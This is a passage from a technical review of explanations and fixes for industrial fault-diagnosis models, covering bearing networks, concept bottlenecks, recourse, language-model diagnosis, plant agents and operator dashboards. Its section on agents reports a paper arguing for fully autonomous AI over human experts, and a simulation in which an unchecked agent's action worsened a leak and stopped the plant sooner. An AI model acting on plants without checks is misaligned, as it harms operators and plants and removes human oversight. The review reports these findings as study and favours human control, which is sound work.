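Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on the decision the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. The insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, and the doctor how they would fare without it.

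### Networks that learned the test rig

Nobody can read a neural network term by term, so experts have to combine explanations with experiments. Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues did this at the bearing manufacturer SKF for *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2021). They trained two networks to identify the location and size of bearing damage, using recordings from a widely used test rig at Case Western Reserve University. The networks classified 94.8 and 96.9 per cent of the test recordings correctly.

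Each network received a spectrogram, an image that shows how loud each pitch is at each moment. Heatmaps of the areas that influenced its output highlighted horizontal bands, which represent certain pitches throughout the recording. A damaged bearing does make the machine ring, but the pitch depends mainly on the machine, and only the rate of the impacts identifies the damaged part. An engineer might therefore mistake the bands for a good sign.

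The researchers therefore altered the images to find out which the networks were using.

| Change to the image | Information removed | Effect on classification |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the loudness of each pitch with its average over time | Rhythm of the impacts | Negligible |
| Give every pitch the same total energy | The rig's resonances | Severe, with only a few classes still partly recognised |

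One network also classified random noise as outer-ring damage with high confidence. On recordings from a second rig at SKF, both networks depended on resonances in the same way, and neither correctly classified any recording of an undamaged bearing.

Liefstingh and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned the rig's own frequency response (how strongly it vibrates at each pitch) and would not work on other machines. They did not test the networks on another machine, and they acknowledge that damage can change a machine's resonances, so the networks may also have learned some signs of damage. Still, the experiments are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps, which showed what pitches the networks responded to but not whether those pitches came from the damage or the rig.

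More recordings of the same faults might not have helped. The heatmaps for a given defect fell into groups that matched the positions of the sensors, as if the networks had learned a separate profile for each position. The images may also have been too coarse for the networks to learn the timing of individual impacts. Each moment in the image summarises 256 readings taken at 12,000 a second, or about 21 milliseconds, while a bearing with 108 impacts a second produces one every 9 milliseconds. If so, the right corrective action is to change the input, and Liefstingh and colleagues recommend processing the signal first to reduce the machine's own contribution.

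### Finding a flaw that nobody has described

The SKF researchers were looking for flaws and knew how test rigs vibrate. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people notice a flaw without these advantages. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal, such as a tag in the photograph. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about such signals.

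| Median rating | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were both warned and shown concept scores clearly rejected the faulty models, and those scores require someone to name the suspicious concept beforehand. Even without a warning, attributions and concept scores lowered the median rating of faulty models from 4 to 3, so they made people less confident in the models, but not enough to clearly reject them.

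The attributions were part of the problem. When a photograph had no tag, its attribution gave little sign that the model relied on tags. When a photograph had a tag, the attribution often highlighted it even if the model did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each attribution resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag. On dog photographs, the simplest method scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed a model that relied on a blurred background.

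Later work also gives reasons to be cautious about explanations. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found in experiments with 1,150 online participants that people were worse at predicting a model's decisions when given uninformative explanations than when given none. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that misleading cues linked to demographic bias can be too diffuse to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason to hope that some explanations can reveal unknown flaws, but it proposes a measure for comparing explanation methods, which does not establish that people notice the flaws.

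Experts in the monitored system may do better than these participants. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a study in which radiologists used heatmaps of lung images to judge whether a model was relying on irrelevant features such as arrows and image borders. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment on sepsis doses, several doctors commented that the readings in the explanation seemed physiologically implausible. A doctor who notices this has reason to suspect the model, but the model may have found a real pattern that the doctor doesn't know.

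An expert who can't guess which wrong cue a model uses can usually say which evidence it should use. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could still classify chest X-rays and eye images with the clinically relevant parts hidden. A model that succeeds without the relevant part must be using something else. The same test would work for a pump model with many inputs. A technician could replace the vibration and temperature readings with normal ones. If the alarm for a damaged bearing remained, the technician would know to examine the other inputs.

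### Correcting a model through named concepts

Some models are built to make correction easier. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts and then calculates its output from those estimates alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

For a product photograph *x*, the concepts $\hat c$ might include "hole" and "uneven tone", and $\hat y$ is the model's estimate of whether the product is defective. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to factory inspection. If the model misses a hole, an inspector can mark "hole" as present. The software then replaces the model's value for that concept with one near the top of the range seen in training and recalculates $\hat y$ without retraining the model.

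The researchers tested corrections on a version of the model trained on good products and artificial defects, but no real defects. Before correction, it ranked a defective product above a good one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a version trained on real defects. Its performance improved as the researchers corrected more concepts, and was close to perfect for most product categories once they had corrected more than half of the concepts.

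Correcting concepts made the model's results worse for transistors and toothbrushes. Both categories have few concepts, and Stropeni and colleagues think that fixing the value of one concept therefore constrains the output too much. An inspector could make an accurate correction and still get a worse answer.

The gains in the other categories may also be larger than inspectors would achieve. The correct values appear to come from the dataset's concept labels, which a vision-language model wrote. Those labels agreed with manual ones 91.3 per cent of the time, but the model's prompt included the type of defect. The corrections may therefore have included information that an inspector looking at a new product would not have.

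In a separate study, 32 people judged whether the system's outputs were correct. Its explanations helped them judge correctly in 73.5 per cent of responses and misled them in 3.1 per cent. For a rival system that explains its outputs in sentences, the figures were 60.7 and 11.7 per cent. These figures depend partly on how often each system was wrong. The participants didn't correct any concepts.

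Changing a concept's value corrects a misreading inside the model for one image, much as a technician might overwrite a bad sensor reading, but it does not repair a wrong link between a concept and the output. For example, a pneumonia model that correctly registers asthma but treats it as protective needs a different weight on asthma. Stropeni and colleagues' system has a second part that looks for unusual areas in the image. Either part can raise an alarm, so an inspector can't cancel an alarm from the second part by changing concepts.

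A lasting repair requires changing the model. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science students marked the concepts they considered spurious, as a first step towards removing them and retraining. Such repairs need to be tested separately, because a model's explanations could come to look right while it still relied on the wrong cue. The experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) include images in which a planted cue appears at random, so relying on it gives a model no advantage.

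### A test with faults in all three places

None of these studies asked experts to decide whether a fault lay in the machine, the sensor or the model. Researchers could test whether experts can do this reliably by planting all three kinds of fault on a test bench. Some pumps would have cracked rings, and others would have miscalibrated sensors. Some healthy pumps would run fast and set off alarms because the model had learned from records in which every damaged pump ran fast. Technicians would receive the alarm alone, the alarm with an explanation, or the alarm with an explanation and the results of the checks in the first table. Half of each group would also receive a warning that the model might be responding to speed.

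The researchers would record where each technician located the fault and what they did first, and report the results separately for machine, sensor and model faults. If 90 of 100 alarms came from damaged machines, a technician who always blamed the machine would be right 90 per cent of the time without ever identifying a bad sensor or a faulty model. Each group would need about 40 independent alarms caused by model faults for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 80 per cent in the share of these faults that technicians recognise.

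Technicians who blamed the model would then propose a repair to it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests judging the repair by how well the repaired model performs on new data. These data should come from another plant, where fast pumps are no more likely to be damaged than slow ones. If explanations helped only the technicians who had received the warning, plants could use them to confirm a suspected fault in a model but would need other tests, such as hiding the relevant readings, to detect a fault that no one suspected.

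## Choosing the corrective action, and who proposes it

A technician who has located the fault still has to decide what to do about it. A worn bearing may need replacing today, or it may last until the next planned stop if the plant runs the pump at a lower load. Choosing between these also requires knowing how fast the bearing is wearing and what a stop would cost.

People also cannot directly set some of the variables in an explanation, such as a pump's vibration. The engineers in Lenzburg could not set the readings on their list either, so they had to reroute wafers instead. Actions differ in cost and in how easily people can undo them. An operator can switch to the standby pump and back within minutes, but a technician who has pulled a bearing off its shaft often cannot put it back. When the diagnosis is uncertain, it can be best to inspect before doing anything irreversible.

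### When to inspect first

Suppose the bearing is worn with probability 0.6, and otherwise the sensor is bad. Replacing the bearing costs 10, and leaving a worn one until it fails costs 50. An inspection that settles the matter costs 1, and fixing the sensor costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the bearing is worn, the expected costs are

$$C_{\text{replace}}=10,\qquad C_{\text{wait}}=50p,\qquad C_{\text{inspect}}=1+10p$$

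When *p* is 0.6, replacing costs 10, waiting costs 30 and inspecting first costs 7. Inspecting first is cheapest, even though the bearing is probably worn, because it avoids a needless replacement four times in ten.

| Probability of a worn bearing | Replace | Wait | Inspect first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Wait |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 2 | Inspect |
| 60% | 10 | 30 | 7 | Inspect |
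| 85% | 10 | 42.5 | 9.5 | Inspect |
| 95% | 10 | 47.5 | 10.5 | Replace |

The choice of action changes when the technician's estimate crosses 2.5 or 90 per cent. An explanation that correctly raised the estimate from 60 to 85 per cent would improve the diagnosis without changing the action. To change the action, it would have to move the estimate past one of those limits or point to a better inspection.

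The inspection also has to be reliable. If it missed one worn bearing in ten, inspecting first would cost 9.4 on average. If it missed more than one in eight, replacing the bearing straight away would be cheaper.

### Changing the prediction without repairing the machine

A counterfactual explanation can look like a repair plan because it describes a change that would cancel the alarm. In the earlier example of the pump with the blocked grease line, the bearing is 22 degrees too hot, and each of the 10 missing units of grease flow accounts for 2 of those degrees. The model uses the bearing temperature but not the grease flow. If the alarm stops once the bearing is no more than 10 degrees too hot, the counterfactual is a temperature reading 12 degrees lower, which several actions would achieve.

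| Action | Fall in the reading | Alarm | Grease supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the thermometer to read low | 12 degrees | Stops | Still blocked |
| Aim a fan at the housing | 12 degrees | Stops | Still blocked |
| Clear the grease line | 20 degrees | Stops | Restored |

The counterfactual is equally true of all three actions. It cannot include the grease line, because changing an input the model ignores never changes the output.

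Research on algorithmic recourse, which studies what people can do to reverse an unfavourable decision such as a refused loan, separates these two things. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They propose looking for the smallest intervention instead of the nearest changed input. In a simple form, the two searches are

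$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Counterfactual:}\quad & \min_{x'}\ \text{distance}(x,x') && \text{such that } f(x')\neq f(x)\\
\text{Recourse:}\quad & \min_{A}\ \text{cost}(A) && \text{such that } f(x_A)\neq f(x)
\end{aligned}$$

Here *f* is the model's decision, *x* is the current set of inputs, and $x_A$ is the set that would result after action *A* took full effect. Working out $x_A$ requires knowing how causes operate in the system. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, cites a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that finds recourse with high probability from the causal graph alone.

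Even perfect recourse would not be enough for maintenance. Changing the model's output solves a loan applicant's problem because the applicant wants the decision itself, but plant operators need a healthy pump. The fan does lower the temperature, so a search for recourse would recommend it if it cost less than clearing the line. To find a repair, the search has to target a condition on the system, such as grease reaching the bearing, instead of a condition on the model's output. Someone has to know that this condition matters before software can search for ways to meet it.

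### Explanations that users rate as actionable

When researchers call an explanation actionable, they may mean only that users thought it would help them decide. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia to judge ten COVID-19 cases each. Models predicted whether each patient needed admission. The clinicians rated three kinds of explanation from 1 to 6 on how easy each was to understand and how much it helped them make a proper decision.

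SHAP charts scored highest on both measures. The other two explanations were a decision tree built around the individual case and a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilistic relationships. Clinicians who found an explanation easier to understand generally also found it more helpful, with correlations above 0.45. The exception was the decision tree, for which the correlation was only 0.17 among emergency doctors and 0.27 among less experienced clinicians. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

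These ratings don't show that the explanations led to better actions. The clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong, meaning that they differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72 per cent of the wrong ones, though some cases were probably borderline. The clinicians also saw all three explanations before answering, so nobody can tell which explanation, if any, persuaded them. The 86 per cent figure, which includes correct predictions, appears to be the one that Ud Din and colleagues described in two ways.

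Gama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Explainer for Rare Events*, designed explanations for workshop staff on the Porto metro. They retell a well-known story in which a train entered a workshop with a compressed-air alarm, the staff replaced the wrong part, and the train returned a few hours later with the same problem. Gama and colleagues also point out that a breakdown on the line costs far more than replacing a part unnecessarily. In the bearing example, a large gap between those costs makes early replacement attractive when nobody can inspect the bearing.

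Their system runs two models side by side. A neural network learns to reproduce the readings of a healthy air compressor and raises an alarm when its error is too large. The second model learns if-then rules that predict the size of that error from the readings. Because failures are rare, the software repeats unusual examples during training:

$$K=\left\lceil\frac{|y-\bar y|}{\sigma}\right\rceil$$

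Here *y* is the network's error for one example, $\bar y$ is the average error and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. An example 3.2 standard deviations from the average therefore appears four times. When an alarm sounds, staff see the rule that applies. For one air leak, the rule was that a high value of one pressure signal predicts a large error. That signal pointed to escape valves that were opening while the compressor tried to fill the tanks.

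Gama and colleagues tested the system on six months of data from one train, which had two air leaks and an oil leak, and report that the rules identified the cause each time. But the rules predicted errors of 1.5 to 1.6 for the three failures, below the alarm threshold of about 2.6, while the network's actual errors were 2.7 to 3.8. The rules alone would not have raised any of these alarms, so they explain only part of why the network did. They also direct staff to a component without specifying a repair, and the researchers did not test whether the rules helped staff choose better repairs.

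### Diagnoses written by a language model

A language model can go further than a rule by writing out a possible cause, how it would produce the symptoms and what to do about it. Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024) built such a system, *FaultExplainer*, for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant often used to test fault detection. The system first uses principal component analysis to detect when the readings are unusually extreme. It then picks the six variables that contribute most to the anomaly score and calculates how far each has moved from its normal average. The language model receives these six changes with a written description of the plant's equipment, flows and controls, proposes three causes and explains how each could have produced the changes.

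The anomaly score detected 11 of the 15 faults tested. Khan and colleagues ran each of those 11 through two models, once with a list of the 15 possible causes and once without.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| True cause among the three proposed, with the list | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| True cause ranked first, with the list | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| True or related cause among the three, without the list | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

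The results without the list are encouraging for diagnosing new faults in plants, although "related" is a looser standard than an exact match. The errors are more worrying because the model's wrong explanations were coherent. When the temperature of one feed varied at random, o1-preview attributed the symptoms to a slow change in the reaction and accounted for all six changes. When the reaction was changing slowly and the model had no list, it attributed the symptoms to a shortage of another ingredient and again accounted for all six. Khan and colleagues trace these failures partly to the six selected variables, which were not closely connected to the true cause. An engineer who saw only those six would have had the same difficulty and might have found the model's account convincing.

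Language models have improved greatly since then, but a test on the same simulated plant shows that they still don't use other diagnostic tools as well as they could. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to classify 150 runs as normal or as one of five faults. The models first worked from the readings alone, then also saw the answer from a simple statistical classifier trained on the plant's faults.

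| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models shown the classifier's answer | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| At least one of the two correct when working alone | 92.8% |

The language models' errors came mostly from not using the classifier's correct answers. When only the classifier was right, they still gave a wrong answer in 140 of 295 cases. The classifier's wrong answer caused a language model to abandon a correct one in 15 of 99 cases. Instructing the models to weigh both sources made them less likely to adopt the classifier's wrong answers, but also less likely to adopt its correct ones. Overall accuracy did not improve. Kim chose a classifier that made enough mistakes to study, so the gap may differ elsewhere. A plant with a well-tested classifier should still check that adding a language model that uses its output doesn't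 make the final diagnosis worse. A plant that cannot train a classifier may still do better with the language model.

Kim's bearing tests also give some support to explanations that use the trade's own terms. On recordings from the Case Western Reserve rig, the models were less likely to change a correct diagnosis after wrong advice if the evidence included the frequencies associated with each fault.

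### From a named condition to a recommended action

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the next step, deciding what a technician should check or repair after a monitoring rule fires. The team turned 118 rules written by engineers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about equipment such as chillers, boilers and air-handling units. The best of 29 language models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 73.6 per cent across types of equipment, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0 per cent in a small comparison. A technician facing unfamiliar equipment could therefore benefit from a model's suggestions.

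The researchers then reversed the comparisons in the rules, so that "above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees", and added "none of the above" as an option. The original action no longer followed from the condition, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63 per cent of the time. None of the eight models tested this way chose "none of the above" on more than 24 per cent of questions. The models seem to have recognised the general form of a rule without fully working out what its condition implied.

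The benchmark tests whether a model can choose the action that fits a condition, but not whether the action is worth its cost. De Silva and colleagues estimated the savings from each model's correct answers, using figures that experts had attached to the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest estimated savings, although Claude Opus 4.6 answered more questions correctly. Plant operators choosing between models should therefore look at which faults each one gets right.

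### Agents that diagnose and act

Some researchers want software to carry out the repair as well as propose it. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, argue for a move towards full autonomy. They write that human experts are limited by their specialities and cognitive biases, whereas AI agents could combine knowledge from many fields and respond faster and more consistently. Their paper is a literature review and does not test this proposal.

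*OperAItor* reports tests of four small language models as agents in a simulated reactor and distillation column, with different checks on their proposed actions. An agent could start standby pumps, change the feed rate, adjust the targets of automatic controllers and request a few emergency operations, but it could not override the independent safety system. Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios.

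| Plant stops in 20 scenarios | No check | Second language-model review | Simulation of the consequences | Rule-based checks | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The agents prevented many stops, even though these models are much weaker than the best now available. They did particularly well when a pump failed and the plant had a spare. However, the comparison is with a plant where nobody responds to the fault, and a human operator would probably have started many of the same spare pumps. The researchers also ran each combination only once and stopped the simulated clock while the agent computed its answer. One set-up took 405 seconds on average to make a decision. A failed reflux pump, which returns liquid to the column, stops this plant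 about seven minutes after the fault, so in real time the agent could have answered too late.

The same experiments show why a diagnosis does not determine the action. In a separate set of runs, a drum that collects liquid from the column was leaking, and an unchecked agent lowered the target for the drum's liquid level. This made the controls withdraw more liquid, and the plant stopped 23 minutes into the run instead of 46. When a simulation checked its proposals first, an agent cut the feed rate and the demand for liquid from the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended. For four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within safe limits. The right response there may be to call for help or shut the plant down in an orderly way, which an agent rewarded only for keeping the plant running might not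 choose.

The leaking drum is a case for human control, and Pashami and colleagues doubt that anyone can formalise the relevant context for software. Someone also has to answer for the decision if it injures a person or ruins a batch. These are good reasons to leave the final choice with experts, provided that they notice when a proposal is wrong.

### Whether engineers catch wrong diagnoses

*LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) describes a tool that reads logs and writes a diagnosis when a test of several connected programs fails. Three developers, each with at least five years' experience, examined its output for 71 real failures from 39 teams. They agreed that 64 diagnoses had identified the root cause or pointed to log lines that did, and they investigated what had gone wrong in the other seven.

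Experts can therefore identify wrong diagnoses when they are assigned to check them. These three knew that some diagnoses would be wrong, belonged to the team that runs the test infrastructure, and met to settle disagreements. A developer in a hurry may read the same diagnosis less critically, and the evaluation did not measure how often that happens.

Other studies from 2026 mostly report engineers' opinions of quality or usefulness. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, by Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), six practitioners at a maker of industrial network equipment evaluated reports on two real failures. They did not consistently prefer reports from several cooperating agents to those from a single agent, which was faster and cheaper. For *ARGUS* (2026), researchers interviewed six on-call engineers about whether an agent's summaries were useful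 and helped them reach a first hypothesis sooner. Such opinions can guide a design, but the clinicians in Pavia also viewed the explanations they saw favourably and still accepted most of the wrong predictions.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) uses a standard more closely tied to whether a diagnosis is useful for repair. Experts again acted as assessors, rating hypotheses about 12 software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles. A hypothesis counted as correct if a fix based on it would be made in the right place.

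Checking only the fault's location may also miss errors. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose microservice failures and compared their reasoning with paths that people had validated. Agents that found the right service often gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread. An engineer who confirms only the location might approve a repair that leaves damage elsewhere.

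### When a review is worth the delay

Whether an expert should approve each action depends on the same kind of calculation as the inspection. Let *q* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *s* the share of wrong proposals that the expert catches, *h* the harm from carrying out a wrong one, and *c* the cost of the review, including any delay. If the expert does not reject good proposals, review pays when

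$$q\,s\,h>c$$

Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong, which is about the error rate of Google's diagnoses, and a review costs 1 unit. If a wrong action would cost 50 units, a review is worthwhile if the expert catches more than 20 per cent of the errors. If a wrong action would cost only 5 units, because an operator can easily undo it, a review costs more than it saves even if the expert catches every error. The Pavia clinicians caught at most 28 per cent of errors. At that rate, a review is worthwhile only for actions that would cost more than about 36 units if they were wrong.

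This supports letting an agent start a standby pump by itself but requiring approval before anyone dismantles a machine. The rule-based checks in *OperAItor* already account for reversibility, and an agent must supply evidence about the pressure and a recovery plan to open the reactor's emergency vent. The delay caused by a review can matter as much as the harm an action could do. If an engineer needs ten minutes to review the response to a failed reflux pump, the plant will stop before the review is finished. For such faults, experts have to decide in advance which actions the agent may take and under what conditions.

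## What an operator's display should show

Operators usually check a diagnosis or approve an action at screens that are already full. In the 10.7 minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, two operators received 275 alarms, according to Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. *Improving Control Room State Awareness through Complex Sonification Interfaces* puts an operator's limit at about 10 alarms in 10 minutes, so these alarms came at about 26 times that rate. When alarms come this fast, an explanation adds to what operators must read, so it should take up space on the display only if it replaces a search they would otherwise make by hand.

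### The Boxberg dashboard

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a dashboard for the coal-fired power station at Boxberg in eastern Germany. Four or five operators watch the station's 900-megawatt Unit Q around the clock. When something unusual happens, they may have to follow hundreds of signals across several screens.

The dashboard's model learned to reproduce the plant's normal readings, and its errors add up to an anomaly score. The operator picks an area of the plant and sees six kinds of information.

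| Element | What it shows | Search it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly history | The area's anomaly score over time | When the disturbance began |
| Similar past events | Earlier anomalies with a similar pattern of errors | Whether someone has met this problem before |
| Signal shares | A ring chart of each signal's share of the anomaly | Which equipment to inspect |
| Actual and expected trend | A signal's measured course beside the model's reconstruction | How far the signal is from normal |
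| Related alarms | The number and text of alarms during the anomaly | Which alarms belong to this event |
| Text | A short summary, with sensor codes in plain words | What the charts and codes mean |

Suppose an anomaly appears in the system that grinds the coal. The history shows a similar event two weeks ago, when, according to the logbook, a field operator found a clogged mill. The largest shares in the ring chart belong to signals from the same mill. Operators in the control room can send someone straight to that mill, although that person still has to look inside.

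The history, similar events, shares and expected trends all come from the same model's errors, so they tend to agree even when the model is wrong. Smearing can also distort both the shares and the expected trends of healthy signals. The alarms are a more independent check because they come from limits in the control system, but a bad sensor could cause both an alarm and a model error.

### What five operators thought of it

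In September 2023 Dix and colleagues presented the dashboard to operators on a training day, then interviewed five of them for about 15 minutes each. The five ranged from trainees to people who had worked at Boxberg for 40 years. They rated each element from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

All five operators gave the ring chart the highest rating because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most also gave the highest rating to the trend comparison, which they now make by looking up a signal's limits in one part of the control system and its readings in another. The researchers had doubted that the alarm list would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm, but the operators valued not having to pick out the relevant ones. They thought past events would help most when the logbook recorded the repair.

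The operators also wanted changes. One asked for a line marking the score at which an anomaly becomes critical, so that nobody would have to watch the dashboard constantly. Younger field operators could not be expected to read the sensor codes at a glance. The researchers added the decoded sensor names and the text summary after the interviews, so the ratings do not cover either.

These are opinions about a demonstration of the dashboard, which ran on exported data rather than in the live plant. Nobody used it to diagnose a fault. The ratings are also a poor guide to which elements could be removed from a crowded screen, because only five people gave them and nearly every explanation scored close to the maximum. They are better evidence of which searches operators find tedious.

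### Evidence on a map of the plant

If a display gives only a signal's name, the operator still has to work out where the signal belongs. Shin, Kang and colleagues, in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (2025), show the evidence on a map of a nuclear plant. Their model uses 391 measurements from 30 systems in a simulator to classify the plant's state as normal or as one of 15 abnormal events. An attribution method then works backwards through the network to give each measurement a relevance score.

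The raw scores highlighted equipment all over the plant, so the researchers added a filter. They built a model of how mass and energy flow between components and used it to trace the paths along which each event could spread. The software shows only the path with the highest total:

$$B^*=\arg\max_B\sum_{c\in B}\ \max_{j\in c}R_j$$

Here *B* is a path, *c* is a component on it, and $R_j$ is the relevance of measurement *j*. If one path has components scoring 0.9 and 0.4 and another has components scoring 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the second is chosen because its sum is 1.5 and the first's is 1.3. The map then omits the component that scored 0.9 unless it lies on both paths. The sum also favours longer paths.

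The researchers examined three simulated events and compared the highlighted systems with those that operators check under the plant's procedures.

| Event | Systems in the procedure | Highest relevance before the filter | Shown to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking steam generator tube | Pressuriser, reactor coolant, volume control tank, charging system | Essential service water, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater | Steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater, pressuriser |
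| Loss of seal water to a reactor coolant pump | Reactor coolant pump | Reactor, reactor coolant pump, reheat steam | Reactor, reactor coolant pump, volume control tank |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Condensate system, turbine exhaust hood | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, essential service water | Condensate system, low-pressure feedwater heater, circulating water |

The filtered map is easier to follow, but it can hide a problem with the model. In two of the three cases, the filter removed essential service water, although the model had relied on it. That reliance might be harmless, or it might mean the model learned a quirk of the simulator. The filter also starts from the event the model diagnosed, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the operator will still see a physically sensible path for the wrong event. A plant could give operators the filtered map and let engineers see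 what the filter removed.

The model classified more than 99.9 per cent of new simulated data correctly. To check the relevance scores, Shin and colleagues replaced up to ten of the highest-scoring measurements with normal values and tracked the model's performance. The model scored 9.38 on a scale where 10 means no loss of performance, compared with 9.69 for a model trained on the same measurements in random order. The highest-scoring measurements therefore mattered, but the model still performed fairly well without them, probably because other measurements carry similar information. This test did not cover the filter. No operators took part, and the researchers call for a usability evaluation.

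### Turning attributions into sentences

Power-station staff may find sentences easier to read than SHAP charts. In *A Case-study Led Investigation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), Amin, Brown and colleagues wrote rules for turning SHAP results into sentences. For each reading, the software checks whether the reading is above or below its average and whether its Shapley value is positive or negative. In a gas turbine example, it described an air temperature of 11.37 degrees as a low value that pushes the predicted power output higher.

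"Low" here means only "below the average of the records". A pump running at part load would have a low flow by this rule even if nothing were wrong. The Boxberg summary has a similar weakness, since it calls any score above the 75th percentile "very high", which includes a quarter of the scores used to set that threshold.

*Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026), a doctoral thesis, applies the rules to wear in the thrust bearings of feedwater pumps. It also plots the results on the pump curve, a graph of pressure against flow that pump engineers already use. Shares are easy to misread, and the thesis itself misreads one. It reports that a higher previous bearing position raises the model's prediction, then takes a negative share in a single case to mean that a higher position would lower it. These can't both be true, because the model is a linear regression. The negative share means that the position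 was below average in that case. A sentence that gave the normal value next to the actual one would prevent this mistake.

Amin and colleagues could not find enough condition-monitoring specialists with time to test the explanations, so they compared the explanations with engineering laws for pumps. This comparison can reveal an explanation that contradicts physics, but it cannot show whether staff understand the explanation or choose better repairs. They also acknowledge that their method cannot link SHAP's correlations to physical causes.

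Language models can write more fluent accounts than these templates, which may make errors harder to notice. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) assumes that a well-written but wrong account misleads operators, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this in its setting. It suggests a test in which about ten people try to pick out the corrupted accounts.

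### One judgement on the model and its explanation

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN project, which included the Boxberg dashboard, reports that designers treat a model and its explanation as separate but operators often do not. As with the misplaced highlights on the chocolate moulds, a crew that finds nothing wrong where the chart points may dismiss a correct alert. A convincing chart could also make a false alert seem correct. The guidebook recommends evaluating the model and the explanation separately. A plant could do the same in daily use by recording whether each alert was right and whether its chart pointed to the right place.

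The guidebook also found that operators think in terms of causes, while feature attributions often reflect correlations. In trials of a forecasting display for a mine's flotation process, which separates minerals from ore, operators found sensor plots more useful than a list of models. Some did not understand the uncertainty bands. Operators valued seeing what had worked before, but past trends drawn over current ones could confuse them. The guidebook gives no figures for how these display features affected decisions.

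### Measured performance and preference

A display that people like does not always help them. In an older experiment, Adhitya and colleagues asked 61 chemical engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated distillation column. In half the tasks, the screen also showed alarms that the software predicted would sound soon.

| | Ordinary alarms | With early warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a diagnosis | 144 seconds | 124 seconds |
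| Average accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy of the lowest-scoring third | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Share of that group's clicks that went to variables relevant to the fault | 78% | 89% |

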